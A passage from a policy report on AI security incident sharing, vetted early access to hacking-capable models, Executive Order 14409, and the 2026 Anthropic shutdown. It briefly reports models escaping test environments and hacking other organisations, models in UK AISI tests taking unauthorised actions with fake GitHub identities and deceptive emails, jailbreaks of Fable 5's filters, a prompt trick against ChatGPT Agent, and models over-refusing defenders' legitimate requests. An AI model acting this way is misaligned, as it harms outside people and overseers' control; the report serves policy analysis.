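Sharing would have been much more valuable in the PyTorch case than in Clearview's. The PyTorch victims worked at many organisations and did not know they were victims, and anyone with the file and the address could have searched for infections. A CLEAR label would have made sense as soon as the maintainers had instructions for users. Clearview's report would have helped other companies mostly as a reminder to check the same setting, and publishing it before Clearview had replaced its keys would have invited theft. A RED or AMBER+STRICT label would have suited the report until the keys were replaced.

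Both incidents happened years before the playbook, so they illustrate its process but are not evidence that it works. PyTorch's maintainers warned their users without the playbook. CISA could have helped most by warning companies that never read the PyTorch website, especially in the week between Christmas and New Year.

One incident involved a badly configured server and the other a substitution trick that works on many kinds of software. Neither involved tricking a model. Lucas asks how AI security incidents differ from traditional ones, and suspects that existing procedures in fields such as finance and health care can be adapted to handle most AI incidents. The case studies support that view, as does Scale AI's opinion that traditional security has most to offer where a model connects to other systems. A third case study, about a hostile prompt, would have better tested the new parts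 of the checklist.

### The line between security and safety

The playbook excludes fairness, ethics and AI safety, by which CISA means risks to life, health, property or the environment. Companies should deal with those matters under their own procedures.

Fairness problems are fairly easy to distinguish from security incidents. It is a security incident if a job applicant hides an instruction in a CV and the recruiter's model follows it. The playbook does not apply if the same model gives women lower scores without anyone attacking it.

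Safety is harder to separate from security. The hospital with the AI assistant can clearly report an email that tricked the assistant into forwarding patients' records. It has nothing to report to CISA if an update makes the assistant misread medical abbreviations. But a security breach can also cause medical harm, for example if an intruder alters the assistant's training data so that it tells patients to eat before a scan that requires fasting. Taken literally, the exclusion would rule out this report because the attack threatens patients' health, but CISA surely wants to hear about harmful attacks on AI. A more sensible reading is that the hospital should tell CISA about the intrusion and handle the danger to patients under its medical rules.

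Even under that reading, the hospital has to know that there was an intruder. On the first day it knows only that the assistant gave bad advice, which could have come from poisoned data, a faulty update or chance. CISA gives the difficulty of finding root causes in AI systems as a reason for sharing early, and a hospital that waits to confirm that the problem is a security one will share late. The checklist partly solves this, because it has a place for suspicious activity that nobody has confirmed as an attack. The safest course is to report bad advice to CISA if tampering is a realistic possibility and to say that it may be an ordinary fault.

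The line fits even less well when a subscriber persuades a chatbot to explain how to make a weapon. The checklist covers the method of attack, since it has an item for hostile prompts. But the harm occurs outside any computer system, which also makes the 2015 Act's protection doubtful.

CISA probably did not have incidents like the escapes of summer 2026 in mind in January 2025. When a model leaves its test environment and hacks another organisation, the victim has an ordinary security incident and can easily fill in the checklist. The developer has a safety failure, and most of the checklist's items about the attacker make little sense because the attacker is its own model. Yet the victim urgently needs information from the developer, such as which systems the model entered and what it copied. The guidance that CISA, the NSA and CAISI issued in October 2026 addresses such incidents directly,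 which suggests that the agencies also saw a gap.

CISA has good reasons to exclude some incidents. Its staff are experts in attacks on computers and would be little help with a chatbot's bad medical advice, and the 2015 Act would not protect a report of a pure safety failure. The exclusion is a reasonable way to divide the work after an investigation, but it is less useful to someone deciding whether to send a first report.

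### What is known of its use

There seems to be no public count of reports CISA has received under the playbook, and no public example of a company using it. Companies may still have used it, since confidential reporting would hide many successes. WaterISAC told its members about the playbook within days in *CISA Releases the JCDC AI Cybersecurity Collaboration Playbook and Fact Sheet* (2025), but it is impossible to tell how many water utilities changed their plans as a result.

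Other signs are discouraging. CISA promised regular updates to the playbook but does not appear to have published a second edition. In September 2025, eight months after the playbook was published, CISA's page on the exercises still described it as forthcoming and offered only the first scenario. The outdated page is minor evidence, but it suggests that nobody was paying the project much attention.

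JCDC also had far fewer people to handle reports. After a contract with the consulting firm ICF expired in July 2025, the group went from more than 100 of the firm's support workers to 10, according to one of Cybersecurity Dive's sources. CISA as a whole has lost about a third of its staff since the start of 2025, according to Axios' *Trump hobbled top cyber agency just as AI learned to hack* (2026). Triage and enrichment depend on experienced analysts who can recognise that two reports describe the same attacker. With so few of them, CISA could still accept a company's checklist but would probably take longer to send back anything useful.

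An opinion article in CyberScoop argued that the playbook would succeed only if companies trusted the government with what they shared. It cited the 2021 ransomware attack on Colonial Pipeline, an American fuel supplier, when many companies worried that details they gave to federal agencies would leak or lead to trouble with regulators. The article recommended applying the legal protections rigorously, setting clear rules for handling reports and providing secure ways to communicate. Those protections have since lapsed once, in 2025, and may soon lapse again. FDD (2026), a Washington think tank, noted that during the lapse some companies said they would keep sharing and others would not say whether they would.

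### The AI-ISAC

President Donald Trump's AI Action Plan, published on 23 July 2025, called for an AI Information Sharing and Analysis Center, or AI-ISAC. The plan assigned the Department of Homeland Security to establish it, working with CAISI and the Office of the National Cyber Director, which advises the president on cybersecurity. The centre is meant to share information about threats to AI security across critical infrastructure, such as power companies, hospitals and banks. This purpose is wider than that of an exchange among AI developers, since most of these organisations buy AI rather than develop it.

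Six months later there was still no centre. On 3 February 2026 Nick Andersen, who led CISA's cybersecurity division, described the project as an "ongoing policy dialogue" and did not know when it would finish, according to Nextgov's *AI info-sharing center is in development, CISA official says* (2026). He said the government was committed to the idea but wanted to get the relationship with industry right, Cybersecurity Dive reported.

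Nobody appears to have announced the centre's opening since. In March the think tank CNAS (2026) still described it as something the plan called for. In July the newest story about the centre on CyberScoop's page for the subject was the one from February. Officials may have made progress in private, but an exchange can only work if companies know it exists, so as of early December 2026 the AI-ISAC is best treated as a proposal.

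It is also less clear than in 2025 who would build the AI-ISAC. The White House set up an AI task force in the autumn of 2026 without CISA. Experts told Geller that CISA's absence could make it harder for the task force to work with operators of critical infrastructure (*As the White House touts its AI task force, CISA is conspicuously missing*, 2026). On 12 November the task force discussed how to encourage banks, energy companies and emergency services to report attacks that use AI, according to EconoTimes' *AI Task Force Weighs Reporting as 2015 Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act Nears Sunset* (2026). The AI-ISAC was supposed to serve much the same organisations.

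### A new centre or the existing ones

One argument for a new centre is that every industry can use the same model. If Health-ISAC's members discover a hidden instruction that makes a popular assistant leak files, banks that use the assistant are in the same danger. If a hospital reported the instruction under an AMBER label, Health-ISAC needs the hospital's permission to warn FS-ISAC, the banks' centre. An AI-ISAC with members from both industries could warn all of them in one message.

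AI developers also lack an obvious centre of their own, because the government does not treat AI as a separate sector of critical infrastructure. A report published in August 2026 called for it to do so, with CISA as the lead agency (Johnson, 2026, *The push to designate AI as the next critical infrastructure sector*). The designation would give AI companies access to more federal services. It would also make an AI-ISAC easier to design, since someone would have to decide which companies belong to the sector.

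The strongest evidence for including developers comes from an attack that Anthropic disclosed in November 2025. A group that Anthropic linked to the Chinese state had used the company's Claude model to attack about 30 organisations, and the model carried out most of the attack. Anthropic detected it through its own monitoring, and CNAS cites that detection as a reason why AI companies and the government must share information. Anthropic could see what the intruder had asked for and which targets came next, while a victim might have seen only an unusually fast intruder.

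IT-ISAC, the technology industry's sharing centre, welcomed the AI Action Plan's attention to sharing but opposed building something new. Its reply was titled *Leverage Existing ISACs to Share AI Threat Information*. The existing centres already have analysts, secure channels, membership contracts and, in many cases, 20 years of relationships. A hospital's security team already reads Health-ISAC's alerts and may not have time for another set. If most attacks on AI resemble the Clearview and PyTorch incidents, the existing centres also already have the people who understand them.

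Denise Anderson, who leads Health-ISAC and chairs the National Council of ISACs, said the council was also considering a cross-industry working group on AI (Health-ISAC, *ISACs confront AI's promise and peril for threat intelligence-sharing*). The group would discuss how ISACs can use AI responsibly in their own work, for example to sort alerts faster. It would need a different purpose, and developers among its members, to do the job of an AI-ISAC.

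A compromise between the two positions has a precedent. Food and farming companies had no ISAC of their own for years, so they met as a special interest group inside IT-ISAC. In 2023 the group became the Food and Ag-ISAC. AI developers and their largest customers could start the same way, using IT-ISAC's staff and contracts, and separate later if they had enough to share. The main risk is that banks and hospitals would see it as a group for technology companies and stay away.

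### Exchanges run by industry

Some AI companies have agreed to share security information with each other without waiting for the government. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum, a non-profit, in 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined in 2024. In March 2025 the forum announced that its members had signed an agreement to share three kinds of information about their most advanced models: exploitable flaws, threats such as attempts to misuse a model, and capabilities of concern. For instance, a developer might tell the others that a new training method had made its model unexpectedly good at breaking into networks.

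An exchange this small has advantages. All of its members build large models, so a warning about one model is likely to be relevant to the others. Every member is big enough to have something to contribute, which makes it easier to insist that they all do. Engineers who deal with the same few colleagues every month can also come to trust them. The agreement at least gives developers a way to pass flaw reports to one another, though outsiders cannot see how much they use it.

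The disadvantage is that the forum shares information only with its members. A hospital that uses a member's model learns about a flaw only if that member chooses to tell its customers. A small developer may have the same flaw and never hear of it. The members are also fierce competitors, so people will reasonably ask what else they discuss.

MITRE took a more open approach in October 2024, when it launched an AI incident sharing programme with more than 15 partner companies. Any organisation can report an attack on an AI system or a failure of one. MITRE removes identifying details and shares the report with a trusted group, and it considers the organisations that submit reports for membership. This is a mild version of the membership rule in the ten-developer example, because contributing is a way to get access. The reports are probably more useful for learning how attacks work than for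 stopping one in progress, because the attacker may have moved to new addresses by the time an incident is written up and anonymised.

In August 2026 the Open Secure AI Alliance added another industry plan, SAFE. Each new exchange may suit its own members, but together they make it harder for a company to decide where to send a report.

| Exchange | Members | What they share | Legal cover | Government role |
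|---|---|---|---|---|
| JCDC | CISA's chosen partners; anyone may report | AI security incidents, vulnerabilities and trends | The 2015 Act, for threat indicators and defensive measures | CISA runs it |
| AI-ISAC (proposed) | Undecided, but meant to reach all critical infrastructure | Threats to AI security | Depends partly on who runs it | Homeland Security is to set it up with two other offices |
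| IT-ISAC | Technology companies | Warnings about attacks | The 2015 Act, as above | None in running it |
| Frontier Model Forum | Large AI developers | Flaws, threats and dangerous capabilities | The 2015 Act for some flaws and threats, but probably not for capabilities | None in running it |
| MITRE | Partner companies and approved contributors | Anonymised accounts of incidents | The 2015 Act, for any indicators in the accounts | None in running it, though MITRE does much of its work for federal agencies |

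The 2015 Act also covers sharing between companies, so developers do not need a federal centre to be protected from lawsuits. The Act would protect developers if CISA hosted the AI-ISAC and took their reports through its usual electronic channels, but probably not if they reported first to a centre at CAISI. A private non-profit with members from industry, like most ISACs, would avoid this problem. The choice of host could therefore decide whether company lawyers let engineers take part.

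Information about a capability of concern, such as a model becoming good at hacking, is probably not a threat indicator, because it describes no particular attack or vulnerability. If so, the Act's antitrust clause would not cover a conversation about it. Such conversations are also commercially sensitive, because they can reveal how far ahead a competitor is. The forum's members presumably rely on their agreement and on careful lawyers, but a contract among companies cannot bind the antitrust authorities. Congress could close this gap when it next revises the Act's definitions.

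### Who needs to hear about an attack

Anthropic's November 2025 case is a useful test of these exchanges because different recipients needed different information from it. Other developers needed to know how the attackers had disguised their requests, in case they moved to another company's model. The roughly 30 targets needed to know that the attackers might be inside their networks. Other companies in the same industries needed addresses and files to search for. Intelligence agencies wanted to know who the attackers were.

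The Frontier Model Forum is the natural place for the first of these, since only developers can search their users' conversations. An ISAC can distribute addresses and files but has no police powers and may not have a contact at every victim. CISA can notify victims in any industry and pass warnings to foreign governments, if it still has the staff. If Anthropic had sent everyone the same full report, thousands of people who could do nothing about the attackers' disguises would have learned of them, and some might have copied the disguises. After the exercise, Lucas similarly found it hard to define one sharing protocol that would suit every participant.

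This weakens the case for a single exchange that receives everything. There is still a good case for having someone make sure that each part of a report reaches the right exchange, and that a small developer or rural hospital that belongs to none of them is not left out. JCDC was designed to do something like this, and the playbook describes the steps, so restoring JCDC's staff might achieve more, and sooner, than founding another organisation.

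If the government still wants an AI-ISAC, it could begin with a group inside IT-ISAC and give CISA a seat. That would cost little and need no new law, and the first year would show whether developers share anything useful. The government would have to persuade several large developers to join together, because none gains much by being first. If they refused to join a group that already had staff, contracts and legal protection, they would probably not join a new centre either.

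## Early access to new models for governments and vetted defenders, 2024 to 2026

ISACs and the JCDC mostly share information about attacks that have already happened. AI developers can also share a model before its public release. Government testers then look for dangers in it, and selected defenders use it to fix their own software before attackers have an equally capable tool.

### What the 2024 agreements produced

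In August 2024 OpenAI and Anthropic each signed an agreement with the US AI Safety Institute, which became CAISI the following year. According to Feiner's *OpenAI and Anthropic will share their models with the US government*, the institute would have access to major new models before and after their release. It planned to suggest safety improvements to the companies and to work closely with its British counterpart, now UK AISI. Both agreements were voluntary, so the institute could not stop a release even if it found problems.

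Late that year the two institutes jointly tested an updated version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and then OpenAI's o1. The institutes shared their findings privately with the developers and published reports on how well each model could help with tasks such as hacking and biological research.

In 2025 the testers also attacked finished products. CAISI examined ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that operates websites on a user's behalf, and found two flaws in the software around the model. OpenAI's engineers first thought other defences made the flaws useless to an attacker. CAISI's testers then combined the flaws with a trick that misled the model, and the attack worked about half the time. It could have let an attacker act as the user on websites where the user was logged in. OpenAI fixed both flaws within one business day of the report.

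The same year, UK AISI sent OpenAI more than a dozen reports about ways around its safeguards against biological misuse. OpenAI addressed some with engineering fixes and others by retraining its filters. Anthropic let both institutes test successive versions of its own filters. The institutes found one method that worked so broadly that Anthropic restructured its safeguards instead of patching them.

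The ChatGPT Agent case supports Sinha and colleagues' argument against separating AI security from software security. A tester who knew only software might have dismissed the two flaws, and one who knew only models might never have found them. But the two companies published their own accounts of the 2025 tests that September and could leave out less flattering results.

In May 2026, Google, Microsoft and xAI made similar agreements with CAISI, and a spokesperson said the two agreements from 2024 continued under updated terms, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026).

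### Claude Mythos Preview

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview but did not release it to the public. According to Quartz (2026), Anthropic said the model could find and exploit software flaws on its own, better than all but the most skilled human researchers. Anthropic also said the model had already found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. Eight months earlier, the seven teams in DARPA's final had found a total of 18 real flaws. The two efforts differed greatly in time and budget, but the gap was too large for those differences to fully explain.

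In 2024, testers mainly wanted to know whether a model would help a user do something dangerous. After Mythos Preview was announced, officials also worried about when it would be released, because people who maintained important software needed time to fix their software before criminals had the same tool. Anthropic expected similar abilities to spread before long, possibly to developers who would be less careful with them.

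Some of President Trump's allies criticised Anthropic for raising the alarm. David Sacks, who co-leads the president's council of technology advisers, said Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had come to Washington in April and "basically said that he had created a cyber weapon called Mythos" (O'Brien, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers*). Within a month of that visit, the administration, which had promised to remove restrictions on AI, was discussing government review of new models. IAPP reports that an early draft of the administration's executive order asked developers to submit models 90 days ahead, and that the final version reduced this to 30.

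### Project Glasswing and Trusted Access for Cyber

Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to a group it called Project Glasswing. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* lists 11 other launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. More than 40 additional organisations received access. Anthropic set aside up to $100 million in usage credits for participants.

By early June the partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026). Anthropic then invited about 150 more organisations in more than 15 countries, provided they met its conditions.

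The figure of 10,000 is the number of flaws found, not the number fixed, and averages about 200 for each of the roughly 50 partners. An engineer who could check, repair and test one flaw every working day would need about ten months to clear 200. Large companies have many such engineers, but some projects in the Linux Foundation's community have only two volunteers. Early access is therefore worth most to organisations that can already make repairs quickly.

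OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber began two months before Glasswing and started from a different problem. A model cannot easily determine whether someone who asks it to find vulnerabilities in "my code" owns that code, but refusing all such requests obstructs the people who protect software. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) describes a system that takes into account the user's identity as well as the request. Individuals verify who they are, and companies can request access for a whole team. Researchers who need an even less restricted model can apply to an invitation-only programme. All users are still forbidden to steal data, make or spread malicious software, or test systems without permission.

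OpenAI also offered $10 million in credits to teams with a record of fixing flaws in open-source software and critical infrastructure. In April, a week after Anthropic announced Glasswing, OpenAI introduced GPT-5.4-Cyber, a version of GPT-5.4 that refuses fewer requests, and planned to admit thousands of individuals and hundreds of security teams, according to Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026). The first participating organisations ranged from open-source security teams to large enterprises (OpenAI, *Accelerating the cyber defense ecosystem that protects us all*, 2026). A limited preview of GPT-5.5-Cyber followed in May (OpenAI, *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber*, 2026).

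| | Project Glasswing, at its start | Trusted Access for Cyber |
|---|---|---|
| Began | April 2026 | February 2026 |
| Who could join | About 50 organisations that Anthropic chose | Verified individuals and companies, with an inner group by invitation |
| What they received | Mythos Preview, which nobody else could use | Fewer refusals from public models; for some, special Cyber versions |
| Credits | Up to $100 million | $10 million, for selected teams |
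| Main protection against misuse | A short list of members | Identity checks, rules of use and monitoring |

The two approaches have since moved closer together. Security teams can now apply for Anthropic's newest restricted model through a Cyber Verification Program, according to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*. OpenAI has narrowed access. In September it limited the most advanced security features of Astra, the first model it rated "Critical" for hacking ability, to a small group of testers (Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026)). In November it announced GPT-6 Cyber, a model for finding and patching flaws that it had trained to give more weight to the user's intent, according to Johnson's *OpenAI debuts GPT-6 Cyber, touting better performance — and safety guardrails* (2026).

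The rules on what members must report are less clear than the rules on who may join. Anthropic promised to share what it learned from Glasswing with the whole industry. OpenAI's launch announcement did not ask users to report their discoveries to OpenAI, the government or one another. A member who finds a flaw in someone else's product is still expected to follow coordinated disclosure, but neither programme replaces an exchange such as an ISAC.

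Developers learn a good deal from monitoring how customers use their models. By default, Anthropic keeps what users of its Mythos models send and receive for 30 days to look for misuse. Those records could include details of unfixed flaws, which would make them valuable to a thief. Anthropic plans to offer automatic monitoring of records that stay on the customer's own systems. Until that option is ready, eligible customers whose existing agreements prevent Anthropic from retaining any data can keep those agreements.

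### Section 3 of Executive Order 14409

Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026 (White House, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, 2026). Section 2 covers the defence of existing systems, including the clearinghouse that became Gold Eagle. Section 3 covers new models, and Trump gave the Treasury, the NSA and CISA 60 days to carry it out, in consultation with several other offices.

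The agencies had to develop a classified way to measure how well AI models can hack, and a threshold above which a model counts as a "covered frontier model". The director of the NSA decides whether a model qualifies after consulting the national cyber director, the president's science adviser, the director of CISA and others. The agencies may share their assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate".

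They also had to design a voluntary framework with AI developers. It would let a developer do three things:

- ask the government whether a model still in development is a covered frontier model
- give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners
- work with the government to choose the trusted partners, who get the model early to help secure critical infrastructure

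In the text, the 30 days come before the release to trusted partners, although news reports often describe them as the period before public release. A developer that followed every step would show the model first to the government, then to the partners and then to the public. Trump set no limit on how long the partners could have the model before the public did, so the public might wait much longer than a month.

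Section 3 does not mention CAISI, which had been testing models under its own agreements for almost two years. Commerce, its parent department, is only one of those the three lead agencies must consult. Giving the decision to the NSA makes sense if the main question is how good a model is at hacking, since the agency has some of the government's best hackers. But the NSA also breaks into foreign computers, and it might want to exploit vulnerabilities found with a model before anyone fixes them. Developers and foreign customers have good reason to ask how it handles that conflict.

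The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) also points out that if the threshold is classified, the government may be able to expand or narrow the review without telling the public. A small developer would have to ask to find out whether its next model crosses the threshold.

Section 3 ends with a limit that it may not be read as authorising a mandatory licence, clearance or permit for developing or releasing AI models. This prevents officials from reinterpreting the voluntary framework as compulsory. However, companies cannot sue to enforce the limit, because under another clause the order creates no rights enforceable in court. The limit also applies only to section 3 and does not affect the government's other legal powers, one of which the administration used ten days later.

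### The order that took Anthropic's models offline

On 9 June, Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which share the same underlying model. Fable 5 was released to the public with strong filters against hacking and other dangerous uses. Mythos 5 had fewer filters and went only to a small number of Glasswing partners.

On 12 June, the US government ordered Anthropic to bar all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, from both models, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. A US official confirmed that the Commerce Department had sent the letter, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026). The department acted under export controls, which normally restrict the goods and technology that may go abroad. Anthropic could not reliably check every user's nationality immediately, so it shut off both models for everyone. Its other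 models stayed available.

The letter did not explain the danger in detail, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). Anthropic later traced the decision to a report by researchers at Amazon, its main cloud provider. The researchers had bypassed Fable 5's filters and got the model to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how an attacker could exploit the flaw. The consultancy RANE (2026) says the report reached the White House from Amazon and raised concern that China could gain access to the model. RANE describes the technique as a way into Mythos 5, whereas Anthropic describes it as a bypass of Fable 5. The filters are the main difference between the two models, so officials may have feared that anyone who bypassed them would have Mythos 5.

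Anthropic argues that the technique unlocked no such ability. Its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that several weaker models found the same flaws when given the same task, and that all the other models it tested could write the same demonstration. One of these was Kimi K2.7, from a Chinese developer, so keeping Fable 5 from China would not have kept that ability from China. Alex Stamos, a former security chief at Facebook's parent company, reviewed an analysis of Amazon's research and also found no risk beyond those that other public models present. He told reporters that almost nobody in the security industry thought the action had a factual basis, according to the Winnipeg Free Press' *OpenAI limits its latest ChatGPT product to Trump-approved customers during cybersecurity review* (2026).

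Anthropic had an obvious interest in this conclusion, but anyone with access to the other models and Amazon's report could repeat its comparison. The government could reply that the comparison covers only what Amazon's researchers obtained, and that officials could not know on the first day what a determined attacker might obtain with more time. That might justify a short pause for Fable 5, but it is a weaker reason to withdraw Mythos 5 from vetted defenders, who had no need to defeat any filters. The directive also restricted access by nationality, which is a poor guide to danger, so it barred a Canadian bank's security team but not an American criminal.

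The US government approved Mythos 5 for a set of American organisations on 26 June. Engadget's *US government allows Anthropic to redeploy its Mythos and Fable AI models* (2026) reported that about 100 regained access then. The government lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 became available again the next day, after 19 days of being unavailable. Anthropic was still negotiating wider access to Mythos 5 for other Glasswing partners, including those abroad.

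To get the models back, Anthropic trained a new filter that blocks Amazon's technique in more than 99% of cases. The filter also blocks harmless requests more often during ordinary programming. Anthropic says that CAISI's researchers tested both the old and new safeguards and found them extraordinarily strong. If that finding applied to the old safeguards too, the government's own testers seem to have disagreed with the reason for the directive.

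The law firm Greenberg Traurig calls this the first known use of export controls of this kind. Anthropic wants a law that lets the government block unsafe models through an open and fair process based on technical facts. In this case, the company had to comply on the day the letter arrived, before learning the reasons.

### A shared scale for jailbreaks

The dispute was hard to settle partly because the industry had no agreed way to rate how serious a jailbreak is. Anthropic began drafting a scoring system with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners. The draft system would score each jailbreak on four criteria: how much ability it adds beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it works for, how easily someone could turn it into a real attack, and how easily someone could learn it.

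On Anthropic's evidence, Amazon's technique would score low on added ability, since weaker models could do the same work. It would probably score higher on ease, because Anthropic says it amounted to asking the model to read some code and fix the flaws. An official who cared most about ease could still call it serious. The partners can use the draft to settle such disagreements only if they also agree how to combine the four scores, and whether a low score on added ability should outweigh the rest. It probably should, since attackers have no reason to use an easy trick that adds nothing to what they can already do.

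Anthropic also promised to give the government earlier access to important new models and their safeguards, notify it of significant jailbreaks, show it reports on attackers before publication, and provide staff and computing power for joint research. These commitments are voluntary, although Anthropic made them when it announced that it had its models back.

OpenAI had a milder experience that month. On 26 June, at the administration's request, it limited its new model, GPT-5.6 Sol, to customers the administration had approved. OpenAI said it did not want such a process to become "the long-term default". It released the model generally on 9 July.

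### The August framework

The White House said it had completed the voluntary framework by the deadline at the start of August but would not say what was in it, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). Officials presented it to companies in Washington on 4 August. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia and some smaller companies attended, according to Nolan's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* (2026) and Forlini's *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (2026). Nolan reports that those present agreed to the arrangement, but the White House did not publish a list of participants. Most of what outsiders know comes from unnamed people who heard about the meeting.

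| | Section 3 of the order | The framework, according to press reports |
|---|---|---|
| Models | Those above a classified threshold for hacking ability | Closed models with state-of-the-art abilities that pose a national security risk |
| Timing | Up to 30 days before release to trusted partners | Up to 30 days before release, with the model nearly ready to launch |
| Reviewers | The federal government; the NSA director decides which models count | Officials from several parts of the administration |
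| Protection of the model | Rules on secrecy, security and insiders | Secure facilities, detailed logs and limits on use by the developer's own staff |
| Trusted partners | The government and the developer choose them together | Unknown |

The companies' acceptance may mean little until someone applies the definitions. Nolan's source said officials had not clearly defined "state-of-the-art" or "national security risk". Models whose weights anyone can download appear to fall outside the framework. Most of the leading ones come from Chinese developers, who would be unlikely to submit them, so the government may only be recognising its limits by leaving them out. But American companies that publish weights fear that customers will prefer closed models with an unofficial seal of government approval.

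The limits on a developer's own staff may prove the most useful part. A model can do harm while it is still inside the company that made it. One of the OpenAI models that broke into the company Hugging Face that summer was unreleased. Government testers have the same problem. In July UK AISI tested Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol with internet access and some safeguards deliberately turned off. Nolan reports that the models took 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations, 17 of them by Mythos 5. They created false identities on the code-sharing site GitHub and sent deceptive emails to software maintainers. The institute is now adding network controls and live monitoring to protect people outside the tests.

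Critics from different political camps objected to the secrecy. Americans for Responsible Innovation, which wants stricter rules, argued that a rulebook known only to the companies it covers cannot protect the public. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, which generally favours lighter regulation, called the arrangement a "de facto licensing regime". The Cato Institute (2026) complained that outsiders would not learn the criteria or the reasons for any decision. Allied governments did not know whether they could qualify as trusted partners, according to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026).

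There are good reasons to keep the benchmark secret, since a developer that knew the test could train its model to score just under the threshold, and attackers might learn something from the questions. Those reasons do not apply to the timetable, the names of the participants or a way to challenge a decision. As of 10 September, the White House had still not published any of the framework, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026).

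Officials had also told CAISI to pause public reports on its model reviews while the order took effect, according to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, which cites the Wall Street Journal. Although the government was reviewing more models than in 2024, it was therefore telling the public less about the results.

### Who gets the head start, and who can lose it

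The argument for vetted access is that defenders need more time than attackers. An attacker needs to find one flaw and use it, while a defender has to find the flaw, write a fix, test it and persuade everyone to install it. If both get a powerful model on the same day, the attacker may exploit a flaw before the fix is installed.

The value of the head start depends on how long it lasts, which may not be long. On a test in which models look for known software flaws, Anthropic's Mythos 5.1, a restricted model, scored 78.3%. Opus 5.5, which Anthropic does not reserve for vetted users, scored 81.3% with its safeguards off. Attackers would have to get around those safeguards to use that ability, so restriction still helps. But defenders' exclusive access seems to last about one model generation, so a small team waiting for its application to be approved may get in as the advantage ends.

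Admitting more people raises the risk that one of them will leak access to a criminal. Suppose each member independently has a 0.1% chance of doing so each year (an invented figure). The chance of at least one leak in a year is then about 5% with 50 members, 18% with 200 and 95% with 3,000. A programme with few members can therefore hope to prevent leaks, while one with thousands has to assume that some will happen and catch the misuse afterwards, as OpenAI tries to do with monitoring. Neither method is clearly better. Monitoring lets a programme admit more defenders, but a short member list works better against an attacker who needs only an hour of access.

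Small teams lose the most when only a few organisations get access. The two volunteers who maintain the free image library would not have been an obvious choice for Glasswing, although thousands of products may depend on their code. They benefit indirectly if a partner that uses the library scans it and reports the flaws, but they receive those reports without the tool that produced them, when many maintainers already have more reports than they can handle. With access, they could check the reports and draft repairs themselves. Section 2 of the order directs CISA to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities obtain covered models where appropriate, but its examples do not include volunteer software maintainers.

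Security teams outside these programmes also face frequent refusals. Axios reported in *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) that the leading models were refusing many defenders' legitimate requests when OpenAI introduced GPT-5.6-Cyber for vetted defenders in August. OpenAI writes in *Cyber Safety* that it wants very few users to need special access. That would be best for small teams, but the Fable 5 episode suggests that refusals could become more common, since Anthropic responded to one mild jailbreak with a filter that increased refusals of harmless requests.

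Researchers can lose access after it has been granted. In August 2026, five researchers told TechCrunch that OpenAI had revoked their places in Trusted Access for Cyber, according to SentiSense's *OpenAI Pauses Model Training and Revokes Access Amid Growing Cybersecurity Concerns*. OpenAI blamed a technical error and told one of them it was "an issue on our end". Nothing suggests that OpenAI was punishing them or tightening its rules, but even an accidental revocation can interrupt a researcher who is checking a serious flaw.

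The Glasswing partners who lost access to Mythos 5 in June had done nothing wrong. The directive followed a report about Fable 5, a different product with different users. Partners could still use Anthropic's other models or a rival's, so the interruption probably did limited damage. It would have done more if a hospital supplier had been using Mythos 5 to contain an attack that weekend.

Both cases are reasons to set rules for withdrawing access as well as granting it. In their safe harbour proposal, Longpre and colleagues ask companies to restore accounts that they suspend by mistake. A vetted-access programme could also give users who lose access a written reason, a named person to appeal to and, unless the user is the danger, a few days to finish urgent work. The government could adopt the same terms for its own orders. Defenders would also be wise to keep a second model ready, though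 this is easy for JPMorganChase and much harder for two volunteers who waited months for access to their first.

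## Gold Eagle, the American clearinghouse for flaws found with AI

Defenders who have a powerful model can quickly find more flaws than anyone has time to fix. Section 2 of Executive Order 14409 addresses this, along with the defence of the government's own computers. Trump gave the Pentagon and the committee that oversees national security systems 30 days to make defending their systems a priority. CISA had the same time to issue binding directives to civilian agencies, and the federal personnel office had 60 days to expand hiring of security specialists. The budget office had to look for existing grants that could support AI tools for detecting flaws, but was not asked to look for money to repair the flaws.

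The section also told the Treasury to form a clearinghouse, in consultation with the national cyber director, the NSA and CISA. AI companies and operators of critical infrastructure could choose whether to join. The clearinghouse had three jobs:

- coordinate scanning, so that two organisations do not unknowingly search the same code
- find flaws, and check that the ones people report are real
- decide which flaws to fix first, and coordinate the repairs and the distribution of patches

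### The launch and the fact sheet

The clearinghouse was due by 2 July. The White House (2026) announced it as Gold Eagle on 14 July and said it was already receiving and ranking flaws. The Treasury manages it, partly because large banks were among the first companies to use Mythos, according to Cybersecurity Dive. CISA helps to run it and supplies the disclosure programme that handles its cases. The Pentagon's role is the least clear. Its head, Pete Hegseth, spoke of "a wartime footing", and the order gives a say to the NSA, which is part of the Pentagon, but the announcement gave the Pentagon no task of its own.

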